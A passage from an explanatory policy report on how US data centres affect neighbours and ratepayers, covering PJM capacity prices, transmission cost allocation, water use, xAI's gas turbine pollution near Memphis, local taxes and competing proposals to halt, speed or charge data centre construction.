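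The word "due" in the table also needs care, because in a market this tight, removing any one of several causes would bring the price down sharply. The monitor's comparison removes every data centre, including those that had been running for years, but the price would also fall without all the hospitals or all the homes with electric heating. PJM's rules affect the price too. In 2024 the monitor calculated that different market rules would have cut the cost of the 2025/26 auction to between $6.7 billion and $12.0 billion, according to PJM (2024), which accepted the simulations but disputed the monitor's conclusions. The largest of those cuts, $8.0 billion, and the $9.3 billion for data centres add up to $17.3 billion, which is more than the auction's total cost, so the separate effects cannot be added together.

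Still, data centres are the growing cause of higher bills. PJM (2025) reported that its forecast peak for 2027/28 was 5,250 MW higher than the one it had used a year earlier, and that data centres accounted for nearly 5,100 MW of the increase. In *US Retail Electricity Rate Trends Analysis*, a study for the utilities' trade association, the Edison Electric Institute, DeCourcey and Saraswat wrote that data centres have generally not raised retail rates. But even they made an exception for parts of PJM, where data centres partly drove up the price of capacity.

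High prices have so far attracted few new power plants, though economists would normally expect them to attract enough to bring prices back down. The 2028/29 auction brought in only about 525 MW of new or upgraded capacity, and the auction before it left PJM 6.6 GW short of its reliability target. The New Jersey regulator blames obstacles outside the market and investors' uncertainty about how many data centres will arrive and what rules PJM will adopt next. For now, households are mostly paying more for plants that already existed.

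### Transmission lines and the Maryland complaint

New transmission lines can raise bills far from the data centres that need them, because a regional formula divides each line's cost among zones. For its largest lines, PJM spreads half the cost over every zone according to peak demand, on the view that a stronger grid helps everyone. It divides the other half according to how much each zone's customers use the line, which it estimates each year by simulating power flows. Neither half depends on whose demand made the line necessary.

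In May 2026 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel (2026), the state agency that represents households in utility cases, asked FERC to find this formula unfair. Over three rounds of planning, PJM had approved more than $22 billion of transmission projects, which the office attributes overwhelmingly to data centres outside Maryland. Virginia has the most data centres, and more are coming in Ohio, Pennsylvania and Illinois. The formula assigned Maryland $2.0 billion of the capital cost, which the office expects to add $1.6 billion to the state's electricity bills over ten years. That is about $26 a year per resident, including what businesses pay. A consultant working for the office projected a further $5.4 billion of capital costs for lines built between 2031 and 2035, compared with $7.1 billion over the previous 20 years.

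PJM (2026) replied that Maryland had brought the case against the wrong party, because only the companies that own the lines may propose changes to the formula. Maryland had by then added those companies to the case. PJM also defended the formula. An earlier method was closer to what Maryland wants because it charged each project to the zones whose demand was overloading the grid. FERC abandoned that method because it could charge the whole cost to the user that finally pushed a line over its limit, even when many others had helped bring it close. The method also fixed the shares of the cost at a single moment, although the equipment may last 40 years or more. PJM argues that under the current method, the yearly simulations will shift costs towards Virginia as its data centres draw more power.

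Two-thirds of Maryland's $2.0 billion comes from the half of the formula that measures use. If the simulations are right, Maryland's customers will use much of what they are paying for, and the office is overstating its case when it says they get no meaningful benefit. The office contends that PJM misapplies the simulations and bases them on speculative demand forecasts. PJM has no figure of its own to settle the dispute, because its planners consider power-plant closures, new demand and market changes together and do not record how much of a line is for data centres.

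The problem is simpler for lines that serve a single site, since it is obvious who needs them. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite an analysis by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, which found that customers in seven PJM states were charged $4.3 billion in 2024 for projects that connect data centres to the grid.

Concentric Energy Advisors' *The Risks of Cost Shifts in Serving Large Loads* (2026) warns that one obvious answer, making the data centre buy the line, could raise household bills. Exelon, which paid for the study, owns several of the utilities in the Maryland case, including Baltimore Gas and Electric. Utilities earn a return on the lines they finance but generally not on lines a customer has bought.

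Concentric modelled a 200 MW customer that opens in 2030 and needs $232 million of grid upgrades. Under today's rules, the customer would pay the ordinary transmission charge every year, which Concentric assumed would grow by about 5% a year. In one alternative, it pays for the upgrades during construction and pays no transmission charge afterwards. By about the seventh year of operation, it has paid less in total than it would have under today's rules, and the gap keeps widening. If it repays the utility over 20 years instead, this happens in about the fifteenth year. Concentric then applied the result to the 20 GW of large customers it expected PJM to add between 2025 and 2030. It estimated that these arrangements would shift $33 billion to $47 billion onto everyone else over 30 years, or $23 to $33 a year for a typical household.

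Those figures depend on the data centre paying for its upgrades instead of paying the ordinary charge. Concentric chose that case because FERC generally forbids charging one customer for both. Maryland wants data centres to pay for the upgrades and for their continuing use of the grid, with credits where appropriate, so the study does not estimate the effect of Maryland's proposal. It does show that a one-off payment for a line can cost the data centre less than the ordinary charge.

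The study also assumes that the data centre stays for 30 years. If it closed in its fifth year, other customers would be better off with the upfront payment, because the ordinary charges would not yet have covered the cost of the upgrades.

### Stranded costs

A data centre can lower everyone's bills while it operates but still cost other customers money overall if it leaves early. In the cheap case in the first table, it adds $100 million a year in costs, and other customers save a total of $83 million a year. If it leaves, they pay the $100 million a year themselves. If the equipment built for it lasts 40 years, the data centre has to stay for about 22 years before the others save money overall, ignoring interest and any replacement customer. Saline Township's power contract runs for at least 19 years, though its exit payment would cover some of the loss.

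It is hard to judge whether AI companies will need the same sites for that long. Demand for their services could be lower than expected, or chips could become so efficient that the companies need less power. Something similar happened in the 2010s, when internet use grew rapidly but data centres stayed below 2% of US electricity consumption through 2015. In most industries, shareholders lose money when a large customer leaves, but a regulated utility can often recover the cost from its remaining customers. This gives it less reason to be cautious about building.

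Customers can also lose money on a data centre that never opens. PJM buys capacity for forecast demand, so customers pay for that demand whether or not it arrives. After the 2027/28 auction PJM lowered its forecast for that year, but the auction had already set the price. Longer commitments would carry more risk. In September 2026 the Maryland Office of People's Counsel's *Immediate action needed to protect customers from data center-driven costs* warned that Maryland households might have to pay hundreds of millions of dollars over 15 years for generation that PJM could soon commit to, based on projected data centres. Monitoring Analytics objects that such plans treat other customers as "a free source of insurance for data centers".

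So far these are warnings about the future. Developers are still building most of the large AI sites, and the price data cannot yet show what happens when one closes early.

### Why the national evidence looks different

The best-known evidence that growth in electricity demand lowers prices comes from a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study, *Factors influencing recent trends in retail electricity prices in the United States* (Wiser, O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, 2025). It compared price changes across states and used regression, a statistical method, to separate the effects of several causes. According to the American Public Power Association's summary, average prices from 2019 to 2024, adjusted for inflation, fell in the states whose demand grew most, while prices generally rose in states where demand shrank. The relationship between demand growth and prices was one of the most stable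 in the analysis.

The first table shows why. In those years utilities spent heavily on the grid, but mostly to replace old equipment that would have needed replacing anyway. Higher electricity sales spread that cost over more units. Rivera Rivota and colleagues also describe a study of large data centres in California, Oregon, Virginia and Mississippi, which found that the data centres paid at least what they cost to serve. In 2025 a typical 100 MW site brought in about $3.4 million more than it cost. The study also estimated that each gigawatt of new data centres could cut household bills at PG&E, the large California utility, by 1% to 2%, because its grid runs at only about 45% of capacity. Such savings depend on regulators making data centres pay upfront for their own grid upgrades.

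The Berkeley result does not rule out harm to households, even in the years it covers, because it concerns the average retail price. A data centre can lower that average without lowering anybody's bill. If a utility sells 10 billion kilowatt-hours at 15 cents and adds 2 billion for a data centre at 8 cents, the average falls to 13.8 cents, but existing customers pay the same as before. Large customers usually pay less, and residential prices rose 33% between 2019 and 2025, before adjusting for inflation, compared with 27% for industry, according to Utility Dive (2026). Companies also look for places with cheap power, so low prices may have caused some of the growth.

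The study's period matters more, because its data end before PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Those prices also pose a problem for any later study that compares states. Data centres in Virginia raise the capacity price in Maryland and New Jersey, where demand may hardly be growing. The comparison would show prices rising in states with little growth, and so could make growth look beneficial even though growth in a neighbouring state had raised those prices.

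Much of the remaining difference comes from how utilities pay for power plants. A utility that owns its plants averages the cost of a new one with the cost of all the old ones, so a new data centre changes the average only a little. In PJM's auction, the extra demand also changes the price paid to old plants. PJM is also short of capacity, while other regions had spare capacity that made growth cheap. Statewide averages can also hide local shortages. Rivera Rivota and colleagues cite research that found wholesale prices up to 20% higher near data centres than in places more than 150 miles away, though the research shows only a correlation.

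The national trend may be changing. In 2025 average residential electricity prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation, after roughly tracking it since 2019. Average prices in Virginia and Texas, two of the states with the most data centres, had been falling in real terms but rose in 2025. Prices would be expected to rise like this if the cost of serving new demand had risen above the previous average cost, but one year is not enough to prove that, and several other things were also pushing bills up.

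Many of those causes have nothing to do with data centres. In California, spending on wildfires adds about 4 cents per kilowatt-hour, almost four times the data centre effect in PJM, and the way the state credits owners of rooftop solar panels may add up to 2.5 cents for other customers. Florida's 2024 hurricanes added between 1.2 and 3.2 cents to residential prices. Repairs after Maine's storms that year cost the average household served by Central Maine Power about $20 a month. Nationally, utilities spent $50.9 billion on local distribution lines and equipment in 2023, 160% more than in 2003, mostly to replace and strengthen what was already there. Natural gas generates 43% of US electricity, so when gas prices rise, electricity prices do too.

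Fuel has also pushed up prices in PJM. Energy prices there rose by half in 2025, and the monitor attributed 58.5% of the increase to fuel and other consumables. Data centres contribute to higher energy prices, because higher demand brings costlier plants into use, but the monitor's $11.11 does not include that effect. Even without the $11.11, wholesale power in PJM would have cost about 36% more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. Most households in PJM would still see their bills rise if data centres repaid everything the monitor has attributed to them.

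## What else does a data centre cost its neighbours, and what does it bring them?

Higher capacity prices in PJM affect households hundreds of miles from the nearest data centre. Most other complaints are about problems closer to the site, and the main benefit, tax revenue, is also local. Both the problems and the revenue vary widely from place to place, largely because developers cool and power their buildings in different ways.

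### Water

A server turns nearly all the electricity it uses into heat, which the building has to move outdoors. Most large data centres do this with a chain of loops, as Masanet explains in *Estimating data center water use* (2026). One loop carries heat away from the servers in air or liquid. A second takes it to a chiller, which works like a refrigerator. The last releases it outside, and this step can use a lot of water. In a cooling tower, warm water falls through moving air, and some of it evaporates, carrying off the heat. A dry cooler instead blows air across sealed pipes and evaporates no water.

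Evaporative cooling uses less electricity than dry cooling. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, quote a technology company's figure that it cuts electricity demand at the company's new Louisiana campuses by 25% to 35% in summer heat, when the grid is under most strain. A town that bans water for cooling, as Saline Township's settlement does, therefore protects its own supply but adds to the region's peak demand, and ratepayers elsewhere may share the cost of meeting it. AI chips may reduce this trade-off because they can run on warm coolant. Masanet calculates that if coolant can enter the racks at 45°C, a dry cooler can work without a chiller until the outside air reaches about 40°C.

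Companies often promise a "closed-loop" system, which residents may take to mean that it uses almost no water. The promise usually refers to the indoor loops, which take little water to fill. For a 100 MW data centre, Masanet estimates a one-off volume equal to what three to eight homes use indoors in a year. The outdoor loop can still evaporate water. One company describes its Indiana campus as a closed-loop system "that recirculates the same water", yet it has secured 8 million gallons a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather.

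Han and colleagues compiled the 2024 water use of five hyperscale operators, estimating some of the figures. The operators withdrew 0.13 to 1.8 litres for each kilowatt-hour their computers used. At those rates, 100 MW of servers running constantly would take an average of 82,000 to 1.15 million gallons a day, as much as 600 to 8,300 homes use indoors. If the industry's water use per unit of computing stays at its 2024 level, data centres will account for about 1% of withdrawals from US public water systems in 2030. They will account for 4% to 7% of the water those systems permanently lose, because they evaporate about three-quarters of what they take, compared with 12% for other users.

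But a town has to build its pipes and treatment plants for the hottest day, and some data centres use hardly any water in cooler weather. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) describes a Microsoft facility in Wisconsin that expected to use an average of 23,000 gallons a day, about as much as 170 homes use indoors, but asked for a peak supply of 700,000, enough for some 5,000 homes. Its peak was more than 30 times its average, compared with 1.5 to 2.5 times for a typical public water user. A company and its opponents could each quote one of these figures accurately and give very different impressions of the facility's water use.

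A data centre can use far more water than other local customers. One planned in Virginia could use 8 million gallons a day, reportedly 30 times as much as the town's largest customer, a beverage bottler. Han and colleagues estimate that 100 MW of servers with evaporative cooling generally needs a peak allocation of 0.5 to 2.5 million gallons a day. In the latest national survey of spare treatment capacity, from 2006, systems serving 10,000 to 50,000 people had an average of 0.84 million gallons a day available. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, and the water authority's representative said "we just don't have the water".

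Money can solve much of the water supply problem, since a utility can work out what a new pipe costs and bill the customer that needs it. A request for 1.2 million gallons a day in a Wisconsin town led to upgrades that cost the developer more than $100 million. But money can't create more water where local sources are limited. According to Virginia county records, raising one project's supply from 2 million to 8 million gallons a day would limit the water available to nearby communities and harm their development, and finding a new source can take 20 years.

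The largest totals critics cite often include water that no town would drink, such as the mostly untreated water that power plants use. Some analysts also count evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs. Estimates of the water consumed per kilowatt-hour of US hydropower can be 4.3 litres or 84, depending on how much of that evaporation an analyst attributes to the dam and how much of it to electricity. Masanet found that differences in method like those in published studies could change an estimate of US data centres' water use about 24-fold. Such totals don't show whether a particular town's supply will run short.

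### Air pollution in Memphis and Southaven

Most data centres burn fuel on site only in backup diesel generators, which run during tests and power cuts. Emissions are far higher where a developer generates its own power around the clock, as Elon Musk's xAI has done in and around Memphis, Tennessee.

xAI's first Memphis data centre, Colossus, opened in September 2024 in a mostly Black, low-income part of the city that already had some of its worst air. The gas turbines powering it started running before the company applied for air permits. Researchers at the University of Memphis, among them Namuun Batbaatar, modelled the emissions the company had reported, and in *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens* they estimated that fine particles in nearby neighbourhoods would rise by about 1%, on top of a level already above the national limit. Satellite data showed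 no significant change in particles. Researchers at the University of Tennessee, working for TIME, looked at nitrogen dioxide and found average concentrations up by 3% and peak levels right around the site up by 79%. Peaks depend on a few days' weather, so the 79% is much the weaker evidence of a lasting change, though a bad hour can matter to someone with asthma.

The city commissioned its own test in June 2025 and called the results both "only a snapshot in time" and "definitive and reassuring", as MLK50 (2025) reported. The test covered two days, which is too short to justify the second description. A 2025 permit now requires 15 turbines at the site to use selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most of the nitrogen oxides from the exhaust by reacting them with ammonia over a catalyst.

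xAI's second data centre, Colossus 2, is also in Memphis, but its turbines are just over the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. In July 2025 Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI that the turbines needed no permit because they were "mobile" (they sat on trailers) and "temporary" (each would stay less than 12 months). xAI had 27 turbines there by the end of the year and 69 by August 2026, with a capacity of about 1.8 GW. Only 14 of the 69 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which cuts nitrogen oxide emissions.

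Qiang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center*, measured the effect from space. From April to July 2026, the air column above the site held more nitrogen dioxide than its surroundings, and the difference exceeded that of the two previous years by about half the area's earlier average level. This was the most unusual increase among 656 US urban locations in any year since 2020. Several checks tie it to the turbines. The increase grew as the company added units and spread in the direction of the 2026 winds, and the two nearest power plants would have had to emit about 75 times as much as they did to cause it.

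The turbines' emissions are less certain. Qiang and colleagues estimated 216 kg of nitrogen oxides an hour from the number of units, their running time and test results for similar models. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (Gauld, Varon and colleagues, 2026) estimated 870 kg an hour from satellite images of the plume, after correcting for how much its method underestimates emissions at seven monitored power plants. The table converts both to yearly totals, as if those rates had held all year, and compares them with the limit for the permanent plant that will replace the temporary turbines.

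| Source of nitrogen oxides | Tons a year |
|---|---|
| Saline Township's backup diesel engines | 35 |
| Southaven's 41 permanent turbines, at their permit limit | 400 |
| Southaven's temporary turbines, Qiang and colleagues | 2,100 |
| Southaven's temporary turbines, Gauld and colleagues | 8,400 |

For the highest figure to be right, turbines without SCR would have to emit about 0.93 kg per megawatt-hour even at full capacity, but tests of two similar units elsewhere found less than 0.4 kg. Pipeline deliveries of gas fit the lower estimate, but that check also relies on the test results, so it confirms only how much fuel the turbines burned. The satellite correction could also be too large, because it comes from remote power plants, while the Southaven plume mixes with a city's. Monitors in the exhaust stacks would settle the question, but Mississippi requires them only for the permanent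 plant, not for the temporary turbines.

Both figures are far above the 400 tons, so SpaceX's pollution controls matter more than which estimate is right. Qiang and colleagues estimate that fine particles formed from the temporary fleet's nitrogen oxides cause about 4.4 early deaths a year, which they value at $49 million. Using a newer study of how deadly such particles are nearly doubles the estimate, and it would roughly quadruple if emissions were as high as Gauld and colleagues believe. These figures exclude ozone, asthma from breathing nitrogen dioxide, and the particles the turbines emit directly. Fitting SCR to every unit would prevent about 88% of the deaths.

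The nitrogen dioxide stays nearby, over an area where about 116,000 people live. Two-thirds of them are in Tennessee and three-quarters are Black. The fine particles travel farther, and half the deaths happen more than 150 km away. Tennessee has 35% of the deaths, Mississippi 18% and other states the rest.

For each megawatt-hour, the temporary turbines do about 3.6 times as much damage through nitrogen oxides as the regional grid. But the grid includes coal plants, and when Qiang and colleagues add sulphur dioxide and soot, the total damage from each is about equal. Turbines with SCR would do less damage than the grid. On-site gas power therefore need not be worse for public health than a grid connection, although it puts the nitrogen dioxide over particular neighbourhoods.

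xAI told Mississippi's permit board that "not a single person around our facilities" would be exposed to unhealthy air, according to Briefly's *Elon Musk's AI Power Plant Approved in Mississippi, Sparking Community Backlash*. Regulators have no way to check that on the ground, because the nearest recently active nitrogen dioxide monitor is 25 km away. The satellites do not settle it either, since they measure the gas in the whole column of air and not the concentration at street level.

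The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposes the permanent plant and represents the NAACP in its case against xAI, publicised a study that put the plant's health damage at tens of millions of dollars a year (*New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution*, 2026). Qiang and colleagues' method would give only about $10 million for nitrogen oxides at the plant's permit limit, so the higher figure must rest on other pollutants or different assumptions.

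The permit board approved the 41 permanent turbines in March 2026 and upheld the permit after a hearing on 9 and 10 November (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). The NAACP had appealed partly because the state did not make xAI pay for emission cuts at other local polluters. The group says the rules require such payments in an area that fails the federal smog standard.

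The NAACP has done better against the temporary turbines. It sued in April under the Clean Air Act, asking for pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. On 30 October federal judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the case (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). She held that the turbines do not count as mobile sources and that the state regulator's assurance did not bind the court. Eleven days earlier, the same court had rejected the US Justice Department's attempt to end the suit. The maximum daily penalty for a single violation is close to the damage Qiang and colleagues estimate, about $134,000 a day.

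Mississippi has ordered the company to remove the temporary turbines in stages, with deadlines that depend mainly on when each unit arrived. The authorisations for all the units with SCR expire at the end of 2026, while those for most of the dirtier units expire between March and July 2027. As a result, the units still allowed on site in January 2027 will emit about 16% more nitrogen oxides per megawatt of capacity than those allowed in December.

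### Noise, land and house prices

The turbines are also loud, as are the fans that cool servers. In February 2026, Mississippi Today reporters clearly heard a constant hum near homes less than a mile from the Southaven plant, according to their story in Our Tupelo (2026). Three months earlier, the mayor had passed on the company's assurance that any noise problem would end within days. Residents have since filed a proposed class action over the noise, and xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to dismiss several of its claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

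This evidence is what people heard, without decibel readings, so it is difficult to compare with a limit such as Saline Township's 55 decibels. A decibel limit can also understate low-frequency noise, because the scale that most noise rules use gives less weight to low frequencies. A resident whose family has lived near the Southaven plant for five generations described the sound as deep and constant. Sound from a single source drops by about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles over open ground, so a developer with a large plot can solve much of the problem through the layout of the site. Dry cooling can make noise harder to control because it requires moving more air.

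Data centres take up a lot of land, which benefits the people who sell it but not those who live next door. In Loudoun County, Virginia, which has one of the world's densest clusters of data centres, they are worth $609 per square foot, about three times as much as other commercial buildings, according to *Data Centers Provide Property Tax Relief for Homeowners* (Bacon's Rebellion). Builders of homes and shops struggle to outbid data centre developers, and *The Future of Property Values and Power in Virginia's Loudoun County* (Data Center Frontier) mentions housing shortages among the county's long-term worries.

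There is little evidence on how data centres affect house prices. The total value of taxable residential property in Loudoun grew by between 2% and 17% every year from 2022 to 2026, so data centres have not caused a general collapse. But that total includes new homes and covers the whole county, so it cannot show whether a house facing a data centre sold for less than the same house two miles away. Noise would make a house less attractive, while a lower tax bill would make it more so. Residents' fears for the value of their homes are plausible, but Loudoun's figures neither support nor refute them.

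### Greenhouse gases

A data centre causes greenhouse-gas emissions through the power plants that supply it, wherever they are, but the quantity is easier to see when the plants are on site. The 41 permanent turbines in Southaven could emit more than 6 million tons a year, according to the company's permit application, which Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition* cites. Actual emissions would probably be lower, because a plant rarely runs at its maximum all year. A hypothetical charge of $20 a ton on the maximum would cost the company about $120 million a year, well over twice the value that Qiang and colleagues put on the temporary fleet's deaths from fine particles.

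The gas-fired capacity in development to power US data centres directly nearly doubled in the first half of 2026, to 189 GW, though developers will probably never build most of it. If they built a tenth, and it emitted at the Southaven plant's maximum rate, it would add about 90 million tons of emissions a year. The emissions from a data centre on the public grid depend on which plants run to meet its demand, so a company's claim to use clean power depends on whether that power comes from new plants.

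Almost none of the climate harm from a data centre's emissions falls on its neighbours, because a ton of carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it is emitted. Opponents who raise climate change at a zoning meeting have a sound complaint, but the zoning board can only move the emissions somewhere else.

### Property tax and the state's share of the cost

Data centres can raise a lot of tax for local government. Loudoun County taxes buildings at $0.805 per $100 of value and computer equipment at $4.15, so $1 billion of new servers brings in about $41 million in a year, about five times as much as a building of the same value. Data centres will supply 45% of the county's local taxes in the 2027 budget year and 69% of the increase in those taxes over the year before, according to the Loudoun Coalition's *FY 2027 Budget Overview* (2026).

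Buddy Rizer, Loudoun County's head of economic development, has recruited the industry for almost 20 years. In the Washington Examiner's *How Loudoun County's commercial tax base initiative turned Virginia into a data center hub*, he said that data centres save the average homeowner about $3,800 a year and credited them with a 48-cent cut in the residential tax rate. Taken as 48 cents per $100, the cut would save about $3,750 a year on an average home worth some $780,000, so his two figures agree. But both figures hold only if the county would not have cut the rate without data centres. House values rose quickly in those years, so the county could have lowered its rate and still raised the same amount. The real saving is therefore probably smaller. Even a quarter of it would be about eight times the $118 a year that data centres' effect on capacity prices could add to an average bill in PJM.

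A homeowner in Loudoun therefore probably gains much more money than they lose. A household in Maryland may pay about the same extra amount on its electricity bill but receives none of Loudoun's tax revenue.

Other counties have noticed how much the tax on equipment can raise. WTOP's *Prince William supervisors near final approval for tax hike on data centers* (2025) reports that supervisors in neighbouring Prince William County moved in 2025 to raise their rate from $3.70 to $4.15, expecting it to bring in another $18 million from data centres. A place that negotiates the tax away gets much less, and Saline Township has approved a tax break.

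Depending on data centres for revenue is risky. Servers lose value quickly, so the tax revenue lasts only while companies keep replacing them. Loudoun overestimated its revenue one year because companies upgraded their equipment more slowly than expected, mostly due to grid problems, and underestimated it the next. Its budget managers have considered setting aside more than $70 million in case revenue falls suddenly, DatacenterDynamics reported.

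States often pay for part of what counties gain. Virginia exempts data centre equipment from sales tax, which cost the state about $1.6 billion in the 2025 budget year, according to the Loudoun County Democratic Committee's *Statement of Support for Eliminating Tax Exemptions for Data Center Equipment*. That is roughly $180 for every Virginian. The committee, which wants to end the exemption, says the original projection was about $1.54 million a year, roughly a thousandth of the actual figure. The state Senate has proposed a repeal that would bring in $1.9 billion in state and local revenue, according to SWVA Today's *Data center industry reaches critical crossroads in Virginia*.

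Rizer defends the exemption by saying the industry has invested more than $200 billion in Virginia, largely because of it. If that is right, the state gave up sales tax it would mostly never have collected, because the equipment would have gone elsewhere. But northern Virginia also had an early internet exchange, dense fibre-optic networks and eager local governments, and the state gave up tax unnecessarily on any company that would have come for those alone. Nobody can observe what the companies would have done without the exemption. Either way, residents of the far southwest of the state share its cost, while Loudoun keeps the property tax from its data centres.

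### Jobs

Companies usually promise jobs as well. In a statement on its Southaven permit, xAI cited "lasting economic growth, job creation and technology leadership", Mississippi Free Press (2026) reported. Virginia's legislative audit commission estimated in 2024 that a typical data centre of 250,000 square feet employs about 1,500 people at the height of construction and only about 50 once it opens. At that ratio of permanent workers to floor space, Saline Township's three buildings would employ around 320 people permanently, for an investment of $16 billion. The construction work is often well paid, but it ends within a year or two unless another project follows, as has happened for many years in northern Virginia. For most places, the lasting economic benefit of a data centre is the tax it pays.

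### Who could charge for each harm

Charges work only if someone has both the power and a reason to set them. The table groups the harms by who bears them.

| Who bears it | Main harms | What they receive | Who could charge for it or limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People within a mile or so | Noise, nitrogen dioxide, perhaps lower house prices | Lower property tax, if they live in the same county | Town or county, through zoning; state air regulator |
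| Customers of the same water system | New pipes and plants, less water for later users | Sometimes better pipes, paid for by the developer | Water utility |
| Households on the same regional grid | Higher electricity bills | Usually nothing | State utility commissions and FERC |
| People downwind, often in other states | Fine particles and ozone | Usually nothing | Federal government |
| Everybody | Greenhouse gases | Nothing from the site itself | National governments |

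The effect of a charge on nitrogen oxides from the Southaven turbines depends on who sets it. Qiang and colleagues' figures imply about $26,000 of damage per metric ton. Fitting SCR to new turbines costs about $13,100 to $14,300 per metric ton removed over 30 years, by a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) costing method. A company charged the full $26,000 would therefore save money by fitting it. If Mississippi charged only for harm to its own residents, the rate would be about $4,700, and it would be cheaper for the company to pay and keep polluting.

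Short stays cause the same problem as distance. On a turbine that stays in one place for a year, SCR prevents damage worth only about 18% of its cost, even counting damage in every state, so neither a one-year permit nor a one-year charge justifies fitting it. But the turbine may then spend decades at other sites, where the same reasoning can apply each time. South Australia bought nine such turbines as an emergency power plant in 2017, and by 2022 they were at two other power stations on 25-year leases. Qiang and colleagues want emission standards that follow the equipment from site to site. The EPA has left room for this in its 2026 turbine rules, and a proposed federal rule on portable turbines went to the White House for review in October.

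## Who wants to stop data centres, who wants more of them, and who wants them to pay?

A data centre's costs often fall on people who don't receive its taxes, so its critics disagree about the remedy. Some politicians and campaigners want construction to stop until new laws are in place. The Trump administration and much of the industry want it to go faster. Others would let companies build as long as they pay the costs they cause. None of these positions belongs to one party, and many people hold parts of more than one.

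### Stop building until there are laws

On 25 March 2026 Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democratic representative from New York, announced a bill for a national moratorium on AI data centres. Sanders's office said in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) that the pause would slow AI down "to give democracy a chance to catch up". Sanders objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" decide the future of the economy.

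The halt would be broad. The text of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* covers any site that develops or runs AI models at scale. It also covers any site above 20 MW with liquid cooling or with racks that can draw 20 kilowatts or more. Work could neither "commence or proceed", so the halt would freeze sites already under construction, and analysts had counted more than 24 GW of those at an advanced stage. Building could resume only after Congress passed laws that met a list of conditions and expressly ended the moratorium:

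- The federal government would have to approve AI products before companies released them.
- Workers would have to share in the gains from AI, and policies would have to prevent it from displacing them.
- New data centres could not raise other people's bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies. They would have to create union jobs, and the affected communities would have the power to reject them.

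Only the last of these conditions is about data centres. The bill lists 16 findings to justify the halt, and just one concerns what a data centre consumes (Meta's site in Louisiana, which will use three times as much electricity as New Orleans). The others quote technology executives and scientists on job losses, surveillance and the risk that AI destroys humanity. Ocasio-Cortez likewise mentioned rising electric bills alongside deepfakes and immigration agents' surveillance of Americans. For people who object to AI itself, data centres are the part of the industry that a government can most easily stop, because they need land, power and permits. A company could pay every cost it imposes on its neighbours and still not answer this objection to AI.

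The Associated Press thought the moratorium bill unlikely to advance in either chamber (Daly, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium*). Nine House Democrats joined Ocasio-Cortez when she introduced her version in June (Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's office, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). The idea has since gained more powerful supporters. On 17 November the campaign group Food & Water Watch hosted a press conference for the bill. Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the House Rules Committee, called there for "an immediate change to the status quo". Chellie Pingree of Maine, who is in line to chair a spending subcommittee, said data centres were "dirtying our air and water" (Times Republican, *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium*, 2026). Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, but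 President Trump could still veto a moratorium.

The most detailed programme for this camp comes from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Its *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026) is openly meant for "stopping, slowing, and restricting" data centres, and more than 40 groups, including Greenpeace USA, endorsed its state and local proposals. The institute argues that the promised economic benefits rarely arrive. By its account, the few states that have calculated their return on sales-tax exemptions for data centres lose 52 to 70 cents of every dollar.

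AI Now also proposes rules on water, noise and electricity costs, and notes that such rules can either limit a data centre's effects or keep it out. Developers therefore have some reason to suspect that some advocates of strict payment rules are hoping for a ban.

### Build faster

Trump signed Executive Order 14318 in July 2025 to speed up federal permits for data centres. It covers projects that add more than 100 MW of demand for AI, and others in which the sponsor commits at least $500 million. The order directs agencies to look for ways to shorten or skip environmental reviews, to open federal land and cleaned-up industrial sites to developers, and to offer loans, grants and tax incentives. It also revoked an order Joe Biden had signed six months earlier, which had also offered federal land for AI data centres, but only if developers brought clean power and covered their own costs.

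An executive order cannot overrule a zoning board, and many data centres need no federal permit, so the order does little about refusals like the one Saline Township's board issued. It matters most for projects on federal land and for the pipelines and power lines that supply data centres.

Supporters of faster building cite growth and competition with China. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, warned in June that a moratorium would undermine the country's efforts to compete in AI, according to PYMNTS's *House Panel Advances Ratepayer Protection Bill Amid Calls for Stronger Action* (2026). Austin Gae, an analyst at a conservative foundation, argued in The Washington Times (2026) that rising energy demand is "a sign of a flourishing economy". He wants to expand the power supply because new plants take about four and a half years to connect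 to the grid and data centres are arriving now.

The evidence on bills gives this argument some support, since growing demand has often coincided with lower prices, and PJM's high prices come from a shortage of capacity that new plants would relieve. But building power plants faster doesn't help a family living beside the turbines, and it helps with bills only if the plants open before the data centres do.

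The administration's stated position is close to what the third camp wants. ABC News' *How bipartisan permitting bill could reshape the energy landscape, including data centers* (2026) quotes Energy Secretary Chris Wright as saying in December that a developer must now supply its own power and make sure the surrounding community "does not see an increase in electricity prices".

### Build, but pay

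Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democratic senator from Rhode Island, told ABC News that the new permitting law "would end data center free-loading". Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, went further in June. He wanted Congress to halt new data centres until it passed a cost bill, the Ratepayer Protection Act.

The appeal of making data centres pay for the damage they do is that projects worth more than the damage can still go ahead, while those worth less become unprofitable. A moratorium stops both kinds, including data centres that would lower other people's bills by sharing the cost of an underused grid and those that would pay for a county's schools.

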